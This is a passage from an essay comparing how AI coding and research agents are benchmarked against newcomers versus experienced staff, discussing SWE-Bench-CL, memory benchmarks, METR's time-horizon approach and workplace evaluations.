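*SWE-Bench-CL* (2025) is closer to the situation of the maintainers and contractors. It takes real issues from a public set of software problems and arranges those from the same repository in a sequence, like the work of a developer who joins a project and stays. It includes only repositories with at least 15 issues. It orders the issues first by when they arose, then by how long a person would need to fix them, shortest first.

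The issues in such a sequence get harder, so an agent's success rate could fall even while it was learning. A fair test therefore also needs a no-memory control. Asawa and colleagues argue that putting existing benchmark problems in a row isn't enough to test learning. Benchmark designers choose problems to be varied and independent, so a strong model may solve the last one without using anything it learned from the first. Asawa and colleagues add that nobody has tested the leading systems on *SWE-Bench-CL*, because its pass-or-fail scores are already near the maximum.

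Because the repositories are public, a model may also start with some of a maintainer's knowledge from its training. The issues in the contractor experiment came from an internal repository, where a model is more likely to be a newcomer.

In their own benchmark, Asawa and colleagues also made some of the agents' experience go out of date by renaming tables and changing formats halfway through the 40 database questions. An experienced employee would face the same problem if their firm replaced its software. The agents often kept early mistaken beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong. Keeping the full history worked better than using systems designed to manage memory. ACE, one of these systems, was the most expensive at $62.80 per full run but achieved only 8.6% of its possible improvement, while the best agent with its full history achieved about a quarter.

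People helped to build all three benchmarks, but their work doesn't provide a human baseline. For *MemoryArena*, annotators found the correct result for each search using only what the earlier searches had revealed. This shows that people can solve the chains of searches, but it doesn't measure how often someone relying on memory across several sessions would succeed. The human times in *SWE-Bench-CL* are estimates for single issues, so they don't include any benefit from having fixed the previous ones. Experts judged whether the tasks of Asawa and colleagues were realistic and whether experience ought to help.

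A comparable human test could have one person make six linked purchases on six different days, with or without a notebook. A second group could work as a chain, with each person passing only notes to the next.

### New hire or experienced colleague

METR argues for comparing agents with newcomers because both sides should start with the same information. Its tasks are self-contained, so neither side fails because it lacks insider knowledge, and the result depends more on skill than on access to a firm's records. Newcomers are also easier to recruit in useful numbers, whereas a repository may have only two or three maintainers, each with different knowledge.

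The opposing argument is that most work isn't done by newcomers. A manager deciding whether to give a job to an agent could usually give it to an experienced colleague instead. METR itself warns that an agent with an eight-hour horizon may not be able to do eight hours of an experienced professional's ordinary work, which draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge.

Results from real workplaces support this warning. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar."

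Naam (2026) makes the strongest claim, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using figures from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam calculates that their models succeed 80% of the time only on much shorter tasks than METR's results suggest. By Faisal's account, these tasks take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while estimates based on METR's results are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

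Missing context may explain part of that difference, but so may other features of real work. Its goals are often vague, and people judge the results more strictly than automatic tests do. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. None of these studies gave one group of agents the firm's background knowledge and withheld it from another, so they can't show how much that knowledge helps.

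Supporters of the newcomer comparison can also reply that whoever set up the agent chose to leave it ignorant of the firm. A new employee needs months to absorb old reports, repair records and customer correspondence, while an agent can search them on its first day. Comparing an experienced employee with an agent that has no access to this material would underestimate what the agent could do at the same firm.

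How far this reply succeeds depends on where the experienced person's advantage comes from. Giving the agent written records should close much of the gap if a maintainer is fast because of facts in those records, but it may help little if the advantage comes from judgement built up over hundreds of repairs. The low gains in the benchmark of Asawa and colleagues suggest that current agents often fail to use experience even when it is available to them. However, those agents had at most a few dozen earlier problems to learn from, while a maintainer may have years of experience.

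Researchers could help settle this by repeating the contractor experiment with two groups of agents. One group would have only the code and the issue, while the other could also search the project's past discussions and repairs. The second group's improvement over the first would show how much of the maintainers' advantage an agent can get by reading.
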